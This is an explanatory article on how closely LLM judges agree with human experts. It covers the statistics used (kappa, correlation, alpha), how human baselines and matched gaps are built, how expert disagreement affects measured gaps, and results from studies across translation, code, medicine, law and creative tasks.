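# How far LLM judges fall behind human experts on different kinds of task

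## What is an LLM judge, and how is its agreement with experts measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score a piece of work or choose the better of two. The work is usually another language model's output, such as an answer to a medical question, a short story, or a report on a dataset. Developers use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work poorly on questions with many good answers. To check whether a judge's grades are reliable, researchers usually have people grade the same work and measure how often the judge agrees with them. The result depends on who the human graders are, how often they agree with one another, and which statistic the researchers use.

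### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt contains the original request, the work to be graded and grading instructions. With the standard prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the judge writes a short explanation that weighs helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, then gives a verdict in a fixed form that a program can read. The prompt may also include a reference answer (a correct or model solution). In 20 trials on maths problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the plain prompt, but only 3 times when it was given a reference answer.

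Judges work in three main formats. In scoring, the judge sees one output and returns a number or a label. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tried a score from 0 to 100, five labels from "very bad" to "very good", the probability of a "yes" when the judge is asked whether the response is good, and a preference against a fixed comparison answer. This choice affected the quality of the resulting rankings nearly as much as the choice of model did. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on three numerical scales. Agreement between people and models was closest on the 0–5 scale and weakest on the 0–10 scale.

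In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two outputs and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. If ties aren't allowed, random guessing scores 50%. Many models tend to pick whichever output comes first, so careful researchers run each comparison twice with the order reversed and count a win only if the same output wins both times.

In rubric grading, the judge marks each criterion on a written list as met or not met. Both *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, and *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) use this format. A rubric replaces one broad question about quality with many narrow ones, and shifts part of the expert's judgement from grading to writing the criteria.

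Developers use an LLM judge's verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and to choose between two versions of a system. They also use them in training, where the judge's preferences replace human ones. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) singles out training as the more demanding use.

### The 2023 result

LLM judges became popular after Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on chat questions more than 80% of the time. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions ranging from travel blog posts to simple algebra, collected answers from six models, and asked 58 people, whom they call "expert-level", to compare the answers in pairs. Most of these people were graduate students, and each judged a random selection of questions, regardless of field.

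On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. When Zheng and colleagues included both, counting the changed verdicts as ties, GPT-4's agreement with humans fell to 66% and agreement between humans fell to 63%.

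Many of the pairs were also easy to judge. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which wasn't trained as an assistant, and agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models of very different ability. The study's finding is limited to general chat questions, on which a strong judge agreed with educated non-specialists about as often as the non-specialists agreed with each other.

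### Agreement on verdicts: percentages and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret but depends heavily on how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people and models compared research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as human annotators on 64% of comparisons and preferred the opposite idea on 10%. In the rest, only one of the two called a tie. Human annotators gave the same verdict as one another on 44% of comparisons and also preferred opposite ideas on 10%.

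Percent agreement also gives credit for luck. Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an LLM judge and an expert each mark the same 100 items as pass or fail, and agree on 80 of them. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. Chance agreement is the rate they would reach if each kept their own overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa measures agreement beyond that rate, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance.

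| | Labels evenly split | Both graders pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 80 |
| Both fail | 40 | 0 |
| Only the judge passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the expert passes | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

In the right-hand column, the judge passed all ten items that the expert failed. This judge is useless for catching bad work, but you can't tell that from the 80% figure. Milder versions of this problem occur in real data. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models grade answers to trivia questions. They found that a judge could agree with humans on more than 90% of answers and still give a model an overall mark more than 10 points away from the human one.

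Kappa can fall far below percentage agreement for reasons besides chance correction. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found 79–85% agreement but kappas of only 0.38–0.51. They attribute the drop to chance correction, but that doesn't fully explain it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement near one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages exclude comparisons that humans called ties, while their kappas appear to include them, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

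Kappa depends on how common each label is, so the same error rate produces a lower kappa on a benchmark where almost everything passes, and kappas from different datasets are hard to compare. Basic kappa also treats a one-point disagreement on a ten-point scale the same as a nine-point one. For rubric items, some researchers prefer macro-F1. For each label, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of items that both graders gave the label, FP the number that only the judge did, and FN the number that only the expert did. Macro-F1 is the average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the table above, macro-F1 is 0.80 for the evenly split case and 0.44 for the lopsided one. The clinical reasoning benchmark uses macro-F1 because its labels are imbalanced, with fewer criteria met than missed.

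### Agreement on scores: correlation and error

When judges return numbers, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the judge's and the expert's scores for item i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the items counts. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, (1/n) Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|.

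A judge can do perfectly on one of these measures and badly on another. Say an expert gives four essays 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a lenient judge gives them 7, 8, 9 and 10. Both correlations are 1, although the judge never gives the same score as the expert and its mean absolute error is 2. Another judge gives every essay a 7. Its mean absolute error is only 1, but its scores don't distinguish good essays from bad ones, and its correlation with the expert is undefined.

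Both problems occur in practice. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the judge's scores correlated with those of human graders at a rho of 0.54. That correlation does not measure the judge's leniency, which averaged 6.4 percentage points. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on answers that three trained annotators with relevant expertise had also graded. Thirty-six models reached a Pearson correlation of 0.80 or more, but nine of those failed a test of whether their kappas were as high as the annotators' own.

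Correlation can also make a judge look worse than it is when the scores vary little. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge and 16 human experts all gave marks close to the maximum on some dimensions. Most of the judge's scores fell within one point of the experts' average, but with marks so close together, there was hardly any ranking to compare.

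### Single items and whole systems

All of these figures can describe agreement on single items or on the ranking of systems, and one can be high while the other is low. For example, an expert and two judges might each mark 100 answers from each of three systems.

| | Expert | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: answers passed | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System B: answers passed | 66 | 66 | 66 |
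| System C: answers passed | 62 | 62 | 72 |
| Agreement with expert on single answers | | 70% | 97% |
| Kappa on single answers | | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Spearman's rho on the ranking | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Judge X is wrong about 30 answers from every system, but it is too harsh on 15 and too lenient on 15, so the errors cancel and the ranking is correct. Judge Y makes only ten errors in 300, but all ten favour system C, which moves from last place to first. As Gera and colleagues point out, tests on single items count a judge's errors but don't show how they are distributed across systems, which is what matters for a ranking.

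In the trivia study, a small model, Mistral 7B, behaved much like Judge X. It agreed with humans rather weakly on single answers (0.66 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa), but its ranking of nine models had a rho of 0.98 with the human ranking. A crude program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response did as well. Song and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared three judges with each other rather than with humans. The judges' rankings of 32 models had a rho of 0.99, while their average Pearson correlation on single items was 0.72. The models ranged from raw base models to strong reasoning models, which made them easy to rank.

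More recent evidence suggests that LLM judges can't be relied on to rank systems well. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models rejudge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Kappa between the models' judgments and the users' votes ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Han and Kim also compared each model's ranking of nine systems with the users' ranking, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. Tau ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The median was 0.67, though Han and Kim had predicted that it would exceed 0.8. Each label was a single user's vote, not an expert's opinion, and the noise in these votes lowers kappa more than it affects the rankings.

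For a leaderboard, a judge only needs to agree with experts on how the models rank. Training on a judge's preferences uses each individual verdict, so a high ranking correlation is poor evidence that the judge is suitable for training.

### The gap

Even when measured with the right statistic at the right level, a judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without the human baseline, which is how well experts agree with one another on the same items by the same measure. The gap is the human baseline minus the judge's agreement with experts. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of work tasks from many occupations, experts in the relevant occupation agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. An automated grader that the developers had trained for the purpose agreed with them on 66%, so the gap was 5 points.

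The table below shows that result alongside four others. Two come from *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which compared models' judgments with existing human ratings on 20 datasets. One comes from *MeditronFO* (2026), which includes a check of a judge against physicians on rubric criteria for health conversations.

| Work and source | Judge | Measure | Judge's agreement | Human baseline | Gap |
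|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational tasks, *GDPval* | Trained grader | Percent agreement | 66% | 71% | 5 points |
| Professional tasks, *MKA* | Agentic judge | Percent agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% | 3.6 points |
| Health conversations, *MeditronFO* | Gemma-4-31B | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 | −0.026 |
| English–German translation, Bavaresco and colleagues | GPT-4o | Spearman's rho | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
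| Chinese–English translation, Bavaresco and colleagues | GPT-4o | Spearman's rho | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

A judge's agreement with experts has to be compared with the human figure to show how far the judge falls short. GPT-4o has a higher correlation on English–German translation than on Chinese–English, but it falls more than twice as far short of the human figure on English–German. Gemma scored only 0.698, but the physicians did no better against each other. The judges' results for *GDPval* and *MKA* are 30 points apart, although their gaps from the human figures are nearly the same size.

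A gap in percentage points can understate how far a judge falls behind human raters when agreement is near 100%. The *MKA* judge disagreed with a human rater on 3.8% of criteria, about 19 times the 0.2% rate at which the raters disagreed with each other. On *GDPval* the rates were 34% and 29%, which is a larger gap in points but a ratio of only about 1.2, so by this ratio the *MKA* judge falls further behind.

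The two figures being subtracted also have to be comparable. Bavaresco and colleagues compare each human rater with a pooled judgement that includes the rater's own marks, which inflates the human figures and widens the gap. The clinical reasoning benchmark avoids this by scoring each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling any disagreement between them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) calls the difference from this kind of comparison the "matched gap", as opposed to the "raw gap". The distinction matters most where experts often disagree or where the raters are not experts.

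## How does disagreement among experts affect the gap?

Experts often disagree, so researchers have to choose whether to score an LLM judge against one expert's verdicts, the majority verdict of several experts, or their average score. That choice can make a judge that is exactly as good as the experts appear better or worse than they are.

### One judge, several references

Suppose three experts and an LLM judge each mark items as pass or fail. Every item has a right answer, which each of the four gives 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The judge is as accurate as any expert, so a fair comparison should show no gap.

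Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. The majority of the three experts is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of items, more often than any one of them. The judge matches that majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of items. If you compare 73.8% with 68%, the judge seems nearly six points better than the experts.

You could also measure how often each expert matches the majority. An expert disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues give the opposite verdict, which happens on 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 16% of items. Experts therefore match the majority on 84% of items, so the judge now seems ten points worse than they are. The experts' figure is too high because each expert's own vote helped decide the majority.

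A matched comparison, like the one in the clinical reasoning benchmark, avoids both mistakes by leaving one expert out and scoring that expert and the judge against only the remaining experts. If two experts remain and a fourth settles their disagreements, the left-out expert and the judge each match the reference on 73.8% of items, so the gap is zero.

The same problem arises when researchers sort items by how much the experts agree. In this example, all three experts agree on 52% of items and split two to one on the rest.

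| | Experts unanimous | Experts split | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Two experts agree with each other | 100% | 33% | 68% |
| Judge matches the majority | 79% | 68% | 74% |

The judge seems 21 points worse than the experts on clear items and 35 points better on disputed ones, even though the judge and the experts are all right 80% of the time overall. The experts' scores of 100% on clear items and 33% on disputed ones follow from how the researcher sorted the items. Leaving an expert out doesn't help, because if the other two agree on a disputed item, the left-out expert must be the one who disagreed.

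### Disputed items in software engineering

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* shows both effects in real data. It reanalyses three sets of human ratings: 1,163 summaries of computer code, each rated by three people; 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes), rated by six volunteers; and 124 code snippets, rated for readability by nine computer science students. The raters know something about code but aren't clearly experts.

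The study sorts items into high, partial and low consensus. A code summary has high consensus if all three raters gave it the same score, partial if two did, and low if all three scores differed. Commit messages were scored from 0 to 4, and one has high consensus if its highest and lowest scores were equal, partial if they were one point apart, and low if they were at least two points apart. Low-consensus items made up only 3–12% of the summaries but 45–50% of the commit messages.

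It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for any number of raters. The version used here counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The raw gap is the raters' alpha with one another minus the judge's alpha with the median human score. The matched gap replaces the raters' alpha with one another with the alpha between one rater and the median of the others. The table gives results for the best judge in each original study, with gaps calculated before rounding.

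| Work | Judge | Judge's alpha | Raters with each other | Left-out rater | Raw gap | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: describing the change | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Commit messages: explaining the reason | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| The same, low consensus only | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.12 |

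On the raw measure, the judges beat people in three of the four rows. With the matched baseline, they fall behind in two of those three, and their lead in the third shrinks to a difference that could be due to chance. The deficit on readability is not statistically significant. A simpler check compares the judge with one rater at a time and averages the results, without using a pooled score. On this check, the human raters were ahead in all nine comparisons across the three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.31.

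Matching the baseline made almost no difference on disputed code summaries, where GPT-4-turbo still led by 0.43 on whether a summary covered the code's content. To find out why, the study put a human rater in the judge's place and used disagreement between the other two raters to identify disputed summaries. The human rater led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Sorting by disagreement can therefore give an ordinary rater a lead of this size, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of superior judgement.

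Newer models did not reliably close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the median score more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-4 at judging descriptions of changes (0.54 against 0.41) but worse at judging explanations of reasons (0.60 against 0.75). The study reused the prompts that had worked best for the older models, which may have reduced the newer models' agreement.

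### When the human baseline is very low

Averaging the experts' scores matters more as the panel grows and its members agree less. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, 16 practising managers and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored ten AI-written business decisions on four criteria. The mean correlation between two managers was 0.158, while the judge's correlation with the managers' average was 0.715. The study concludes that the judge agrees with the experts' collective opinion more consistently than one expert agrees with another.

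That compares agreement with an average of 16 people to agreement with a single person. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each manager, so the average is easier to predict. A fairer baseline is one manager's correlation with the mean of the other 15. If every pair of experts has the same correlation r, and all their scores have the same variance, one expert's correlation with the mean of k others is:

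r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

To see why, set each expert's variance to 1. One expert's covariance with the mean of the others is r, and the variance of that mean is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Dividing r by the square root of that variance gives the formula. With r = 0.158 and k = 15:

0.158 × √15 / √(1 + 14 × 0.158) = 0.612 / 1.792 ≈ 0.34

The fair comparison is therefore 0.715 against about 0.34, which cuts the judge's lead from 0.56 to 0.37. The judge still predicts the panel's ordering of the decisions much better than a typical manager does. This is plausible because a single manager's scores include personal quirks and lapses that averaging across the panel mostly removes.

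The size of the lead is uncertain. The correlations between pairs of managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88, so the assumption of equal correlations is rough. The managers' scores also clustered near the maximum, averaging 4.58 out of 5, which left little room for them to agree on an order. The judge was much harsher, averaging 3.53.

When people barely agree with one another, even a gap of zero is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team labelled what had become of research questions in astronomy, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.17. The judge agreed with the professionals slightly better than the non-expert did, but no model agreed with either well enough for its labels to be reliable. Pairs of models agreed with each other at around 0.6, so anyone who had checked the judge only against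 other models would have thought it far more reliable.

When human annotators disagree enough, a judge that guesses can pass a statistical test of whether it can replace one of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes such a test, with a margin that widens as the humans disagree more. In its simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. The paper recommends the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

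### Experts or crowdworkers?

The choice of human raters can affect measured agreement more than the choice of statistic. SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, has separate scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B score the same summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The model's scores had an average correlation across these four qualities of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' scores.

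The crowdworkers don't seem to have been careless, since their scores were consistent. One crowdworker's scores correlated 0.62 with the average of the others, compared with 0.76 for one expert with the other two. Against those baselines, the same judge is 0.21 behind the experts and 0.58 behind the crowd. The experts' scores barely correlated with the crowd's either, at 0.01 to 0.07.

The experts and crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. Differences between the 16 systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on which article was being summarised. Their ratings are therefore of little use for comparing summarisation systems, however consistent they are.

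The experts scored the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's first scores. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. The crowdworkers scored once, alone. Some of the judge's 0.21 shortfall may therefore reflect the experts' access to one another's scores, which the judge never had.

LLM judges sometimes agree with crowdworkers more than with experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested three models on MultiPref, a dataset in which both groups compared pairs of responses. Where the two groups' majorities differed, all three models matched the crowd more often. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the crowd in 46% of these cases and the experts in 34%. This may be because developers often train models on the preferences of paid crowdworkers, though the study did not test this.

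### Do judges fail where experts disagree?

Disagreement among experts limits how well a judge can do, since nobody can closely match a target that is partly random, and it is often used to explain large gaps. But if the disagreement comes from random error, it also lowers the experts' agreement with one another, and the gap may shrink. In the next table, the judge is right on 80% of items throughout, and only the experts' accuracy varies.

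| Experts' accuracy | Two experts agree | Judge agrees with one expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 77% | 13.5 points |
| 80% | 68% | 68% | 0 points |
| 70% | 58% | 62% | −4 points |

An LLM judge looks better by comparison when experts make more random errors. So if real judges fall further behind on work that experts dispute, the cause must be something other than those errors.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test because it kept the items, judges and raters the same and varied only the criterion. Five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people, whom the study does not present as experts, also scored each answer. Of the three criteria, "task quality" covered requirements that a rater could verify, and the study treats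 the other two as subjective. The figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Two people | Judge and person | Judge as share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |

People agreed less with each other on the subjective criteria, but the judges' agreement with them fell much more. Random error in the human scores can't account for this. That error affects both scores when two people are compared, but only one when a judge is compared with a person, so the judge's correlation with people should fall only in proportion to the square root of the correlation between people. For linguistic acceptability, this predicts a judge correlation of 0.418 × √(0.357 / 0.474) ≈ 0.36, but the actual correlation was 0.207.

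Random error in the judges was not the main cause of the gap either. Averaging several judges cancels their individual errors, and on task quality the average of two matched a left-out human rater. On the subjective criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that averaging any number of these judges would not be enough. The judges agreed with one another on linguistic acceptability about as well as people did (0.356 against 0.357), so they seem to have shared a standard that differed from the human one.

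This is strong evidence that the criterion matters, but weaker evidence about why. Only one criterion counts as objective, and "hallucinations" is grouped with the subjective ones even though someone could in principle check whether an answer contains invented facts. The models may also know less about good usage in Odia or Marathi than native speakers do. Disagreement among raters separated task quality from the other criteria, but within the subjective group it did not predict how far the judges were from people.

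Within a single criterion, LLM judges don't necessarily fall furthest behind experts on the disputed items. In one check on the commit messages, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* used five raters to sort the messages and set the reference, then scored GPT-4 and the sixth rater against it. On the clearest messages, the sixth rater's alpha was 0.93 for descriptions of changes and 0.76 for explanations of reasons, and GPT-4 scored significantly lower on both. On messages whose explanations the five raters disputed, the gap between GPT-4 and the sixth rater was only 0.04, which could be chance.

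*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) has a similar case. Llama 3.3 70B labelled how AI models respond when users disagree with them. The hardest label has four options for what happens to the model's original claim. On that label, the judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two experts. The study suggests that the distinctions are hard for everyone. But where the two experts agreed, the judge matched them on only 45% of responses, compared with 84–96% for the other labels. That figure rose to 85% when the four options were merged into two, keeping the claim or dropping it. The judge apparently missed finer distinctions that both experts could make.

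### Disagreement over interpretation and taste

Experts can also disagree because they read the grading rules differently or value different things. In that case, averaging their scores won't bring the result closer to a right answer, and an LLM judge can agree well with the panel overall without reflecting the views of one of its members.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found such a case in the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers out of 10, using the same official rules and reference answers. Alpha among the examiners was only 0.36, but most of the disagreement came from three answers. Without those answers, alpha was 0.73, close to the 0.79 among three leading models.

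Three answers to a company-law question reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the provision that is decisive in the reference answer. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0–1 with unusable reasoning and 7–8 with good reasoning, but it's unclear which range applies when a decisive citation is missing. One examiner gave the answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

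Of the 26 judges, 22 scored the disputed answers generously, with an average of at least 5, and three fell between the generous and strict scores. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. The generous group included large and small models from many developers.

This does not count as a failure by the usual measures. The examiners' correlations with one another average 0.60 over the 15 answers, and Claude 4.6 Opus's correlations with the three examiners average 0.68, so by this measure its gap is negative. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing the judge that agrees best with the panel would make the problem worse, because a judge that shared the strict reading would score lower. Similarly, in the simulations in *AltRA-Test*, a model that followed the smaller of two groups of annotators rarely passed when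 the larger group dominated.

Three answers and one dissenting examiner are weak evidence for a general rule. But the dissent doesn't seem careless, because the strict examiner read the rules the same way on all three answers and graded the other 12 only slightly more harshly than the other two examiners did. If that reading is legitimate, the strict examiner's grades aren't wrong just because the other two disagreed.

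In creative work, experts can differ even when the instructions are clear. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) call agreement around shared professional standards "convergence" and legitimate differences in taste "divergence". They asked 28 creative professionals to compare and score AI-made adverts, brand images, product videos, web pages and app designs. The professionals agreed more on whether the work followed the prompt than on its visual appeal. One reviewer described an advert as "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

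Agreement also changed during a project. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among rankings to 1 for identical rankings. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.55 in the final edits, as reviewers turned to things they could check, such as typography and contrast. For landing pages, W fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the end all the pages worked, and reviewers increasingly chose by personal preference.

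The study tested no LLM judge. Low agreement alone also doesn't prove that the differences are matters of taste, because the final landing pages had similar scores and people disagree more about the order of things that are nearly equal. Having the same professionals rate the same work again some weeks later could help separate taste from random error, since only stable preferences should repeat.

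*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a judge can learn one expert's preferences by comparing judges fitted to individual experts with judges fitted to the group. Experts often disagree about business ideas, as researchers do about the novelty of research ideas, according to the study. The personalised judges matched their own experts better than the group judges did. They would have had nothing to learn from purely random disagreement, so at least some of it reflected consistent differences in what the experts valued. On tasks like this, a judge's gap from the average expert can differ from its gap from the expert whose opinion the user wants.

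## What do studies that cover many kinds of task find?

Figures from separate studies are a poor guide to which kinds of work LLM judges grade well, because they can differ a lot even when the judge and the work are the same. Bavaresco and colleagues report a correlation of 0.35 between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, while Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, report 0.54. The first figure is Spearman's rho averaged over four qualities, with random scores replacing the 13% of GPT-4o's replies that contained no usable score. The second is a Pearson correlation, apparently over all 6,400 ratings at once.

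Results also depend on who the human raters are and what the judge is scored against. Narayanan's judge agreed fairly well with experts but hardly at all with crowdworkers on the same summaries. The judges that Mukherjee and colleagues tested did slightly worse than people on task quality. They would have seemed to do better than people if the study had scored them against the raters' average, because their correlation with that average was 0.519, while the correlation between two raters was 0.474.

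A single study can hold the judges, prompts and measure fixed while the task changes. The cleanest design is fully crossed, meaning that every rater grades every item. Li and colleagues used one to compare grading scales, with items from six benchmarks that mixed objective and open-ended questions. Broad studies rarely do this with experts, since few people are qualified to grade both a Chinese translation and a photograph of a skin lesion. Most broad studies reuse ratings that other researchers collected, so each task has its own raters and needs its own human baseline.

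### Differences between datasets

In 2024, Bavaresco and colleagues assembled Judge-Bench, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items, and used it to test 11 models as judges. Newer models have since replaced all 11, so the scores are out of date, but the spread between datasets is still informative. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation on graded ratings, 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across datasets. The table shows its results on eight sets of ratings for which the study estimated a human baseline.

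| Work judged | Raters | Measure | GPT-4o | Human baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of news summaries | Non-experts | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Quality of news summaries | Non-experts | Rho | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Plausibility of replies in written dialogue | Non-experts | Rho | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Plausibility of replies in phone calls | Non-experts | Rho | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
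| Replies in chats about given facts | Experts | Rho | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Replies in chats with an assigned persona | Experts | Rho | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | Crowdworkers | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Soundness of logical reasoning | Experts | Kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Most of these gaps are somewhat too large, because the baseline compares each rater with a pool that includes that rater. The last row is an exception because its experts agreed with one another on everything. The largest gap in the table is therefore on propositional logic, a highly checkable subject. GPT-4o had at most five tokens (word fragments) for its verdict, so it couldn't work through the argument first. Bavaresco and colleagues also let models reason before answering, but this did not help consistently across datasets.

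The negative figure for safety also has a mundane explanation, since models preferred answering "unsafe" or "unsure" to calling anything safe. On another dataset, about medical questions, GPT-4o gave a usable verdict only 35% of the time, and random verdicts replaced the missing ones. These scores reflect how developers trained models to handle sensitive topics more than how well the models could tell good answers from bad ones.

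The four smallest gaps all involve non-expert raters. Bavaresco and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in graded ratings, where every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. But the two groups rated different datasets, so the pattern could also arise if the non-experts had easier tasks.

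Even within one type of task, agreement can vary widely between test sets. On English–German translations from 2020, GPT-4o's correlation (rho) with professional translators was 0.63. On those from 2023, which professional or semi-professional annotators rated on a longer scale, it was 0.22. For Chinese–English, it fell from 0.54 to 0.17.

One part of Judge-Bench allows a more controlled comparison, because experts rated GPT-3's reasoning for the same two qualities on questions from four sources. GPT-4o's rho with the experts was 0.82 on school maths problems, 0.57 on both sets of reading questions, and 0.49 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All six models in the main results agreed with the experts most on maths. There is no human baseline, so the experts may simply have agreed more with each other on maths too.

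Calderon and colleagues use a matched comparison to ask whether a model can replace a human annotator. For each item, they leave one annotator out and check whether the model or that annotator comes closer to the remaining annotators. They then calculate two shares:

- ρ_model, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator
- ρ_human, the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model

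Ties count towards both ρ_model and ρ_human. The model beats the annotator if a statistical test supports ρ_model > ρ_human − ε, and it passes overall if it beats at least half of the annotators. The allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model, is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it would replace.

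The test covered ten datasets and six models from 2024, two of which couldn't process images. These are the results with a plain prompt.

| Task | Raters | Models that passed | ρ_model for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowdworkers | 5 of 6 | 0.93 |
| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
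| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 2 of 4 | 0.62 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 | 0.76 |
| Relationship between two words | Crowdworkers | 2 of 6 | 0.73 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowdworkers | 1 of 4 | 0.53 |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0 of 6 | 0.77 |
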